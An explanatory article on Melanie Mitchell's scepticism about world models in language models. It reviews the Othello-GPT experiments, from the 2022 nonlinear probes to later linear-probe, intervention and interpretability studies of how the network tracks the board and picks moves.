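# Melanie Mitchell on Othello-GPT and whether language models have world models

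## The Othello-GPT claim and what Mitchell means by a world model

In 2022, a group of researchers, most of them at Harvard, trained a small neural network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, yet they reported that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Their report soon became a standard example in debates about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Some researchers, including the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, think this training gives an LLM a *world model*, an internal representation of how some part of the world is or works, while others think it produces a huge store of half-memorised text and rules of thumb.

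Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whose research, according to its profile *Melanie Mitchell*, centres on abstraction, analogy-making and visual recognition in AI systems. She reviewed the Othello evidence in a two-part post published on 13 February 2025. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* asks what a world model would have to be, and *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* asks whether anyone has found one. She concluded that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs. She saw some evidence for them in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, but also evidence that those networks rely on large collections of local rules. Her view has changed little since. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes something like a world model, or a collection of them, and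 that she did not think LLMs had that capacity yet. By August, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she was also complaining that the field lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

### The game and the network

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4 (the letters stand for rows, the numbers for columns). Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens with E3, the white disc on E4 sits between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White replies with D3, which traps the black disc on D4 against the white one on D5 and turns it white. If Black then plays C5, two discs flip: D5, caught in the column between C5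 and E5, and D4, caught on the diagonal between C5 and E3.

So D4 has gone from black to white and back in three moves, though nobody played there. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for every square on which a player can place a disc. The four centre squares, including D4, are full from the start and have no word, so a network that keeps track of D4's colour has to infer it entirely from moves on other squares.

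The network is a transformer, the same general design that LLMs use. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier moves), and represents each move at each layer with 512 numbers, called activations. After every move it scores each of the 60 words, and training adjusts its weights to raise the score of the move that came next. The weights, including the vectors that stand for the words, start out random. Nothing in the set-up specifies that C4 lies below B4, that there are two players, or that there is a board.

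Li and colleagues used 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves for most of their experiments. They trained a second version on about 140,000 championship games between human experts. They then tested both versions on games neither had seen, checking at every step whether the top-ranked next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained copy. The championship version had roughly one training game for every 180 that the synthetic version had, so the gap between the two trained versions may have nothing to do with expert play.

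To test whether the network had simply stored the games, the researchers trained a fresh network on another 20 million games. Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4, and they left out every game that began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network's error rate was 0.02%, which pure recall of sequences cannot explain. The test is a little weaker than it looks because, as the researchers concede in a footnote, different orders of play can lead to the same board, so the new network may have seen many of the test positions in training. The test also doesn't rule out that the network relied on a great many local rules about small patches of the board. It could learn these rules from the D6, E3 and F4 games, and most of them would still work after a C5 opening.

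### What the 2022 paper claimed

Li and colleagues used probes to find out what the network was doing if it was not reciting. A probe is a separate classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. Here the fact was whether a given square was black, white or empty, and the better of their two kinds of probe got it wrong less than 2% of the time at the best layer. That low error rate doesn't mean much unless the probe is simple. Jacob Andreas of MIT, who has run similar experiments on language models, explained why in his 2024 lecture *Language Models as World Models*. If the probe is itself a deep network, a good score may show only that the probe has learned to work out the answer itself.

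The researchers also altered the network's activations mid-run so that the probe decoded a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match it. They claimed evidence of "an emergent nonlinear internal representation of the board state" that plays a causal role in the predictions. The claim covers one network and one game. They left natural language to future work and suggested, as an intermediate step, studying language models whose training text happened to include game transcripts.

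The paper's introduction describes world models as "understandable models of the process producing the sequences", but its experiments look for the state of the board at a given moment. That state doesn't include the rule that turns one board into the next, which is part of the process.

Kenneth Li, the paper's lead author, went further in a popular article for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). He retells the work as a parable about a crow that sits outside a window, hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many visits begins to call out legal moves of its own. One day the owner of the house finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current game. A prankster rearranges the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. Li thinks it fair to conclude that the crow relies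 on more than surface statistics, and he declines to comment on whether it understands anything. That conclusion is modest, but he answers the title's question by saying that the experiment supports the view that "these language models are developing world models", which a reader could easily take to cover ChatGPT. Li himself notes later in the article that for real LLMs we know, at best, a small fraction of the world model behind the text.

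### Mitchell's four requirements

Mitchell introduces the subject with older systems that scored well for bad reasons. Researchers trained one network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and found that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In the training photographs, rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions. A language model that judged whether one sentence implies another relied on how many words the two shared, and did dramatically worse on sentences where that trick fails. A third system played the video game Breakout with great skill, but its performance plummeted when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly have noticed.

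Given cases like these, a near-perfect score on legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In Mitchell's view, the older systems lacked the compressed models people have of how parts of the world work. These models capture causes, and people can run them forward in their heads. She gives the example of a street scene with a woman on a phone, other pedestrians and a dog. A driver coming upon it can tell at once why everyone is behaving as they are, guess what will happen next, and answer hypothetical questions, such as what a loud honk would do.

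"World model" has no agreed definition, so she quotes three from the AI literature and draws out what they share. A world model sits inside the system, and

- it captures something causal about the world, as opposed to a large set of statistical associations;
- it is abstract, or compressed;
- it is cheap to use ("algorithmically efficient" is the phrase she borrows), so that getting an answer out of it takes little work;
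- it is relevant to the tasks the system performs.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* clarifies two of these by applying them to Othello. A representation is not abstract if it is tied to this particular version of the game and would not easily adapt to, say, a 10×10 board. It is efficient if it is easy to use for answering questions. Mitchell grants that Othello-GPT's board representation is causal and relevant, but says that nobody has shown it to be abstract or efficient.

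The word "causal" shifts in meaning between the definitions Mitchell quotes and her assessment of Othello-GPT. In the definitions, a world model captures causal structure *in the world*, which in Othello presumably means that placing a disc makes certain others flip. She credits Othello-GPT with a causal representation because altering the encoded board alters the network's predictions, which is causation inside the network. A representation could easily have one property without the other. For example, a stored picture of the board can drive the choice of move without capturing why discs flip. If anything, the shift favours Othello-GPT, since the second sense is easier to satisfy.

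### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree, so "Does a network have a world model?" may not be a yes-or-no question. He sorts models by the questions they can answer and how much work a user must do to get the answers, using examples that all concern the solar system. Mitchell adopts his scheme.

The bottom level is a lookup table, a fixed list of questions with stored answers. A lookup table for Othello would list every possible sequence of moves with the legal replies to each, but there are far too many sequences to list.

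A map is better because readers can use it to work out facts that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is. A picture of the current Othello board is a map in this sense. It shows who holds D4 and who is ahead, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the legal moves from it.

A map doesn't show how things change over time. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, can show when the next eclipse will fall if someone turns its crank. An Othello orrery would take a board and a move and produce the next board. But an orrery can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its maker built the orbits into the gears, and an Othello orrery would be limited in the same way. Answering such questions takes a simulator, which computes the motions from the forces and can therefore start from any arrangement. An Othello simulator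 could handle a different starting position, a bigger board or a changed rule for flipping. The more capable models are harder to build. Andreas remarks that one could build the map in the Stone Age and the orrery in a Renaissance goldsmith's shop, while the simulation requires semiconductors and takes far more effort to set up.

The fact that a probe can read the board shows that Othello-GPT has at least a map of it. The map is up to date after every move, so something in the network updates it, much as a crank moves the planets in an orrery, at least over the course of a real game. Mitchell also uses the orrery comparison to explain what a successful linear probe would show. She points out that maps and orreries have users, but it is unclear what uses a model inside a brain or a machine. In Othello-GPT, the obvious candidate is the later layers, which use the encoded board to choose a move.

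Andreas and Mitchell have similar views of LLMs. In August 2024, Andreas put them "somewhere between maps and orreries" in ordinary text generation, and thought they might rank higher when given tools or room to write out intermediate steps. Mitchell counts word embeddings as map-like and the tracking of who does what in a story as perhaps orrery-like, and knows of little evidence that LLMs have anything like a causal simulator. Even if they agreed on all these placements, they could still disagree about how high on the scale something must be to count as a "world model".

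### A definition that stops at the map

Three of the people behind the original experiment have since said where they would begin. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wanted a definition that an experimenter could test. Put in terms of Othello, it runs as follows. Let $w$ be a game in progress, and let $\alpha$ be the function that turns the game into a list of moves. Cut the network at some layer. Everything before the cut is a function $f_1$ from the list of moves to activations, and everything after it is a function $f_2$ from activations to predictions. Finally let $\varphi(w)$ be the board as a person would describe it, square by square. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

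$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

A simple function $g$, called a probe, computes the state of the world from the activations. "Simple" means that $g$ belongs to a class fixed in advance, such as the linear functions.

On its own, this would count far too many things as world models, and most of the paper is about excluding trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the same information directly from the input. The paper's example is geography. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough map of the world, so finding such a map inside a language model does not show that the network built it. The condition also excludes part of the Othello board. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its word has appeared yet, which a linear function of the move list can compute. So if simple means linear, knowing which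 squares are empty does not count as learned, and the claim depends on the colours of the pieces.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output. The word is also commonly used for a representation that appears suddenly during training, but that is not the meaning here. Information about sentiment is unsurprising in a network whose job is to report sentiment. Othello-GPT's job is to name legal moves, which give clues to the board, but many different boards allow the same moves. A world model is *causal* if its content determines some aspect of the network's output. The paper's example is a single unit in a network trained on Amazon reviews, whose activation tracked the reviewer's mood. When researchers held the unit at one value, the network produced positive text, and when they held it at another, it produced negative text.

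Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say their notion of a world model is "map-type" in Andreas's sense. They do not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions, and they call their criteria relatively weak. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most a "local" world model, which applies to only some kinds of input.

They share one of Mitchell's main worries. They argue that good performance alone doesn't prove that a program has a world model, since a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, and it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game. They disagree with her about $f_1$, the computation that builds the board. Suppose $f_1$ consists of many separate rules, each of which deals with one pattern on a few squares and is sometimes wrong, but the errors mostly cancel out. The board then comes out right nearly every time. A simple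 probe can read it, no simple function of the move list could have supplied the colours, and the later layers use the result. This network passes every test in the 2025 paper but fails Mitchell's, because a large collection of rules about particular squares is not compressed and doesn't help on a larger board. The requirement that a model be learned sets a minimum on how much work $f_1$ must do, but it doesn't limit how many separate rules $f_1$ can use, as Mitchell's requirements do.

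The example is plausible. In an appendix, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow the equation to hold only approximately, and they give Othello-GPT as a case of a network that has an internal world model and still uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". A later study found such rules in the network. Mitchell relies on that study and could be describing the same facts when she compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by adding circles to circles.

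The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. Mitchell admits that nobody has defined the term rigorously, and she doesn't say how many rules a model can contain before it counts as a collection of rules rather than a compressed model. She also thinks that people probably rely on a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb. But how Othello-GPT computes the colour of D4, and whether the same computation would still work if the game changed, are factual questions that a definition can't settle.

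## What probes can read from the network

Asking how Othello-GPT computes the colour of D4 assumes that the network computes it at all. The first evidence that it does came from probes. Mitchell first thought the probes might have done the computing themselves, but she later changed her mind. In October 2026, a reanalysis measured how much of the probes' success the list of moves alone can explain.

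### The 2022 probes

Li and colleagues fed games to the trained network and saved the 512 activations at a given layer after each move. A short program can replay the same moves on a real board, so they also had the true contents of every square. For each square they trained a classifier that takes the 512 numbers and outputs a probability for black, white and empty. They trained it on 80% of the examples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for each of the eight layers. (They divided the examples at random, so positions from one game could end up on both sides. Later researchers held out whole games and got much the same accuracy, so this doesn't seem to have mattered.)

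They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying every activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A nonlinear probe first computes a set of such sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of what is left. The extra step lets it combine activations in ways that no single weighted sum can match. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

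| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probes reached an error rate of 1.7% at layer 7, or about one wrong square per board. The best linear probes got about 13 squares wrong per board.

For comparison, always guessing "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 47% according to a footnote. The main text must be about right, because a square is empty a little under half the time on average as the board fills from four discs to 64. The footnote presumably gives the accuracy of the guess instead of its error rate.

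The 52.95% figure also helps explain the first row of the table. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest at random would be wrong about 26% of the time, roughly the error rate of both kinds of probe on the random network. The linear probes did only a little better on the trained network. If all their mistakes were on occupied squares, they got the colour wrong on nearly two in five of those squares. This is why Li and colleagues called the network's representation of the board nonlinear.

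### Mitchell's objection

Prominent researchers including Chris Olah of Anthropic and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, were impressed by these results. Mitchell wasn't, and she explains why in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only to predict moves, but they trained the probe directly on board states. The probe can therefore learn to exploit anything in the activations that helps to predict the board. Suppose the activations contain only a compressed copy of the moves so far, with no representation of the board. Because the moves determine the board, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could decode them, work out what they do to its square, and score very well. The probe, rather than the network, would then be computing the state of the square. A linear probe isn't powerful enough to do this.

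This is a specific version of Andreas's warning about powerful probes. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the same caution about the 2022 experiment. Neel Nanda shared the worry in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, his write-up of the work that eventually changed Mitchell's mind.

The test on a network with random weights partly addresses the concern that a nonlinear probe could replay the game itself from any record of the moves. Such a network still keeps some information about the moves, as Li and colleagues point out, so a probe that could do this should have done well there too. The nonlinear probe was wrong on a quarter of the squares, hardly better than a linear probe. So training made a big difference to what the probe could find.

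Comparing trained networks with untrained ones doesn't show what training changed. A random network scrambles the moves, while a trained one might sort them, perhaps by player and by how recent they are. A probe that fails on the scrambled record might do quite well on the sorted one. The comparison therefore can't rule out Mitchell's hypothesis, which is about a trained network that stores moves.

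The other details in the 2022 paper are suggestive at best, and on this evidence Mitchell's scepticism was reasonable. The nonlinear probes' error on the network trained on synthetic games fell steadily from 11.3% at layer 1 to 1.7% at layer 7. The network may have been building a representation of the board over several layers, but it could also have been organising its record of the moves better. Probes with more hidden units did better, which would happen if the probes were computing part of the board themselves, but also if the network represented the board in a complicated form.

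### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, then an independent researcher and now at Google DeepMind, was also suspicious, because he expected networks to store the features they compute as directions in activation space, where a linear probe can find them. While looking at individual neurons, he noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to D1 being white and E2 being black on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This switching suggests that the network stores whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. That would make sense because Othello-GPT has to predict both players' moves, and a legal move for Black becomes a legal move for White if every disc changes colour.

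The opening from the previous section shows the difference. After E3, D3 and C5, the disc on D4 is black, then white, then black. But the player about to move is White, then Black, then White, so D4 holds an opposing disc every time, and its label stays at "yours". The disc on E3 never flips, yet its label goes from "yours" to "mine" and back as the turn passes. (Here "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.)

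To see why a linear probe fails here, suppose the network stores two numbers that matter for a given square. The first, $m$, is $+1$ if the disc there is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours". The second, $t$, is $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is.

| About to move | Disc on the square | $m$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Black | white | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| White | black | $-1$ | $-1$ |
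| White | white | $+1$ | $-1$ |

A linear probe for colour needs weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $am + bt + c$ is positive when the disc is black and negative when it is white. The scores for the two black rows add up to $2c$, and so do the scores for the two white rows. So $c$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can tell the colours apart because $|m + t|$ is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, and two hidden units are enough to compute it. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe can read off $m$.

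Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared linear and nonlinear probes on the original network, using 1,000 held-out games. With black, white and empty as the labels, linear probes were right about 75% of the time and nonlinear probes about 98%. With mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 99.5%, or about one wrong square in every three boards, though accuracy drops towards the end of the game. According to Nanda, Wattenberg, who was also an author of the 2022 paper, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear, while Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing some computation on top of a linear one.

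The finding doesn't depend on one set of weights. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and got almost the same probe accuracy, about 75% with colours and 99.5% with relative labels. They and Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move. One head attends to the moves of the player about to move, and another to the opponent's. This is some evidence that the network itself encodes the board in relative terms, and that the relative labels aren't just a convenient choice.

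Labelling a disc "mine" requires knowing whose turn it is, and the researchers supply that information. This may shift some of the work from the probe to the labels, but it is a single fact, the same for all 64 squares, and it doesn't show which discs have flipped. The network also appears to represent whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained linear probes on another copy of the network to read which colour moves next, and they were right more than 99% of the time. Counting moves isn't quite enough to work this out, because a player with no legal move has to pass.

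Mitchell was probably right that the 2022 probe did some of the computation. But if Nanda's guess is correct, the probe only combined whose turn it was with whose disc was on a given square, which is much less computation than replaying the game.

Mitchell uses "mine" for the player who just moved, while Baldwin uses it for the player about to move. This difference doesn't affect the results, because swapping the two labels only swaps two sets of weights in the probe.

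Mitchell says that Nanda's result made her rethink her position. She was "quite impressed" by it, and more so after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claims. She doesn't describe their attempts. Her change of mind follows from her original argument that a nonlinear probe, unlike a linear one, could compute the board.

### How much the moves give away

A linear probe can still succeed when the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a wide enough network with random weights computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth target. In their simulation, which had only two hidden quantities to recover, linear probes did as well on a random network as on a trained one once the random network was about 100 units wide.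 Training did help in the image models they tested, and they leave board-state probes to future work.

Othello boards are evidently harder than that, since linear probes did badly on Li and colleagues' random network, which was 512 units wide. But those probes were trained to predict colours. For the relative encoding, Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34–37% on a random network. Answering "empty" every time would score higher, so something probably went wrong in fitting that probe, and I would not rely much on the comparison.

 

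Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a more useful baseline. He asks how well one could predict the board from simple facts about the moves, without the network, and calls the answer the floor. He built it up in three steps:

- The move number and the position of the square give 62% accuracy.
- Adding whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and how far it is from the latest move, gives 66%.
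- Adding whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago gives about 80%.

The last baseline predicts the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Most of its accuracy comes from the empty squares, which are easy to predict. On occupied squares it is right only about 64% of the time, because so many discs flip after being placed.

Garg then measures how much of the remaining distance a probe covers. The moves fully determine the board, so the highest possible accuracy is 1, and the gap between that and the floor is the *headroom*. The share of headroom that a probe recovers is

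$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the floor, and 1 means that it reads the board perfectly. When both the probe and the floor use linear classifiers, the relative encoding gives

$$U = \frac{0.986 - 0.803}{0.197} \approx 0.93,$$

while black, white and empty give

$$U = \frac{0.745 - 0.762}{0.238} \approx -0.07.$$

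A linear probe for colours provides no information beyond who placed each disc, even though its accuracy sounds respectable. A linear probe for relative labels recovers nearly all the information that flipping adds. Garg checked this by giving a linear classifier both the record of who placed each disc and the network's activations. Including the activations raised the classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points for relative labels but didn't improve it for colours.

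The result for the original nonlinear probe is less clear. Garg's version reached 89% on colours. The best floor he could build from the placement facts was 80%, so the probe covered 45% of the gap between that floor and 100%. But he trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and he treats his probe accuracies as lower bounds. Their probe reached 98.3%, which would cover about 90% of the same gap. This comparison is rough because the 98.3% and the 80% come from different test games, but it suggests that the 45% mostly reflects the smaller training set.

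Garg also warns that a baseline that approximated flips with rules of thumb would be higher, and would lower every score. Hazineh and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this might matter. In their network, linear probes reached 90.8% accuracy after the first layer, and a one-layer network gave about 91%. One layer has little room to work through a long game flip by flip, so it presumably approximates the flips. If 90.8% is the baseline, the later layers' 99.5% still closes about 95% of the gap to perfect accuracy. This isn't a true baseline, because the probes use the network's activations, but a tougher one would have to be much higher than 90.8% to account for the later layers' accuracy.

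Mitchell's original objection is weak against the relative probes. They compute only weighted sums, which can't replay a game, and inferring each disc's current owner from who placed it would get about a fifth of the board wrong.

Linear probes can read more than the board. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped, and these scored about 97% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and can also tell whether a move is illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps no disc or because it is out of turn. The legality result is less surprising, because the network learned to predict legal moves.

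The flips are closer to what Mitchell means by a model of how the game works, because they are the changes that turn one board into the next. But Cao and colleagues caution that decoding the state of a game reveals little about how a network captures its structure. A probe could also decode the flips from a network that uses a large collection of local rules.

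## What changing and dissecting the network shows

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a simple case in which one part of the activations encodes the world perfectly but the later layers use only another part. Researchers tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board by changing that board while the network was running and checking its moves. Others analyzed how the network computes the board, and their findings gave Mitchell her main reason for doubt.

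### Changing one square

The intervention by Li and colleagues starts with a game in progress and a probe that reads the board correctly. Suppose the disc on E6 is white, and the researchers want the network to continue as if it were black. When they trained the probe, they kept the activations fixed and adjusted the probe's weights. Now they keep the weights fixed and adjust the activations $x$ in small steps,

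$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

until the probe reports a black disc on E6. Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $B'$ is the board they want it to report, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The network then carries on from the altered activations.

Editing the activations after a single layer was not enough. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on C4, but the probe detected the original disc again one layer later. They had altered only the activations for the latest move, and the next layer still drew on the unaltered activations for earlier moves. So they repeated the edit after each later layer. Editing the last five layers worked best. Starting sooner disturbed layers that had not yet formed a reliable board, and starting later left too few layers to use the edited board.

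The researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of the network's top-ranked moves. They then added up the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move counted as two errors. They ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could have produced the altered board and 1,000 in which it could not. After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards, or about one wrong move in every 17 boards, and 0.06 errors on the unreachable ones. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same altered boards.

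This bears directly on Mitchell's worry that the nonlinear probe was computing the board itself. If the activations had held only a record of the moves, changing them until the probe gave a different answer would probably have garbled that record. Nothing would then have led the later layers, which have no access to the probe, to produce the right moves for the altered board. The edit could still have worked if it happened to turn the record into that of another game leading to the altered board, which is far-fetched but possible for boards that legal play can reach. No such game exists for unreachable boards, and the edits worked at least as well on those. So the later layers must be responding to something close to the contents of individual squares.

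Li and colleagues call the unreachable boards a "stringent test" because they are so unlike the training games. But every line on an unreachable board can still look ordinary. If the later layers check each line separately, they will handle an unreachable board as easily as any other. The low error on unreachable boards is therefore good evidence that the network uses the board, but it is not evidence against a collection of local rules.

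Mitchell credits the causal finding to Nanda and colleagues, and mentions in a footnote to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that Li and colleagues had demonstrated it too. This makes their 2022 evidence look weaker than it was. She was unimpressed by the 2022 paper because of a concern about decoding, which an experiment in the same paper had largely answered.

### Adding a vector

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler edit, and its success is even harder to attribute to the probe. Their linear probe has one vector for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty" for each square. They added a multiple of the "mine" vector to the activations at each layer to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", and added the "empty" vector to erase a disc.

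| Edit | Errors with the edit | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Nanda and colleagues, after move 30 | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| Nanda and colleagues, cancelling a flip | 0.49 | 1.69 |

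The vector for a square is the same whatever moves led to the position. If the activations held only a record of the moves, the change needed to flip one disc would differ from game to game, so no single vector could make it. The probe's training helped to find the vector, but a fixed vector can't work out the board from the moves.

The result for erasing is the most striking. Othello never removes a disc, and no training game contains the same move twice, so a network that worked from the list of moves would hardly ever predict a move on a square where someone had already played. After the researchers erased a disc, the legal moves must often have included a move on that square. The network averaged only 0.02 errors, so it can rarely have missed those moves.

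For the experiment in the last row of the table, the researchers picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the vector for "flipped". The network's predicted moves shifted towards those for a board with that disc unflipped, but less reliably. So the network makes some use of the information about flips that probes can read. Cao and colleagues leave for future work the equivalent test of the probes that tell legal moves from illegal ones.

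Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, changed several squares at once by adding several vectors together, and the errors stayed close to zero. They tried a range of strengths for every test board, so the result shows that a suitable strength exists, but a single fixed strength might do worse.

Their paper also has some bearing on whether the representation is compressed, as Mitchell requires. A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that learns one set of codes for the squares and another for the contents, then combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with a little over half as many parameters. Squares close together on the board tended to get similar codes. About 60% of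 the squares with the codes most similar to a given square's were also its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control experiments. The encoding therefore reflects some of the board's geometry. But they decline to claim that the network itself keeps separate codes for squares and contents, and they didn't study how it computes the board.

### Moves that come before the board

If the network always computed the board before choosing a move, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the first at which the network's provisional top-ranked moves were all legal. They obtained the provisional moves by sending an intermediate layer's activations straight to the output step. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes right in an earlier layer than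 the board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

An obvious explanation is that the network may use a shortcut late in the game, such as checking whether an empty square has certain discs around it, because few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Yet the table shows that editing the board still changes the moves after move 30. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, or that it makes a quick guess in the early layers and later uses the board to refine it.

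Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *causally complete* if it determines all of the network's output. Othello-GPT's board representation affects its output both early and late in the game, but it is probably not causally complete.

The network also becomes less reliable towards the end of a game. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The probes also lose accuracy late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network tracks the board less closely because shortcuts work well enough, or uses shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the board.

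### A bag of heuristics

In July 2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Nanda published an interim report on how Othello-GPT computes the board. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics", many local rules, each of which is often but not always right.

The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one rule in detail. The students began with a position in which the probe's result for C4 was inconclusive after layer 0, the first of eight, and correctly "yours" after layer 1. They traced part of the change to a single neuron in layer 1, which is active when the latest move was A4 and pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Those squares lie directly below A4, so a disc on A4 often captures them, but it may instead capture discs along row A or on a diagonal.

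The students looked at 50 games. In six, B4 or C4 was empty when someone played A4, and the neuron stayed inactive. They found a second neuron that suppresses it when B4 is empty. In seven others, B4 or C4 should have been "mine", but the neuron was active and pushed the encoding the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake by layer 4 at the latest. So the rule was right about B4 and C4 in 37 of the 44 games in which the neuron was active. It accounted for only 20–25% of the original change at C4. Two other neurons that push squares below A4 towards "yours" also contributed. The students report that the rule does not carry over to equivalent squares elsewhere on the board.

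They found a tidier arrangement in the layers that choose moves. The students count 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each of them a line from an empty square through "yours" discs to a "mine" disc, and they looked for neurons that detect them. (A count of the lines on the board gives 1,036 only if it includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play.) They scored each neuron with

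$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the neuron's active moments at which one of its patterns was really there, and the recall $R$ is the share of the patterns' appearances at which the neuron was active. An F1 above 0.99 means that the neuron makes almost no mistakes of either kind. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each serve a single move matched 75.2% of the patterns at that level. With all neurons included and a threshold of 0.9, the figure was 90.6%.

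"Heuristic" seems the wrong word for these neurons. As Li and colleagues noted in 2022, the rule of Othello has exactly this form, since any one of several lines can make a move legal, and each line needs the right discs in the right places. A network with an accurate detector for every pattern would be applying the real rule, written out separately for each square, rather than a rule of thumb. The A4 neuron, by contrast, follows a rule of thumb whose result later layers may have to correct. The phrase "bag of heuristics" fits the way the network tracks who owns each disc better than the way it picks moves.

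In layers 3 to 6, switching off a single pattern neuron lowered the probability of that neuron's move by only 1.5% on average and raised that of other squares by 0.03%. In layer 7, it instead raised the probability of the move by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. The students suspect that these neurons even out the predictions, because the training games were played at random, with all legal moves equally likely.

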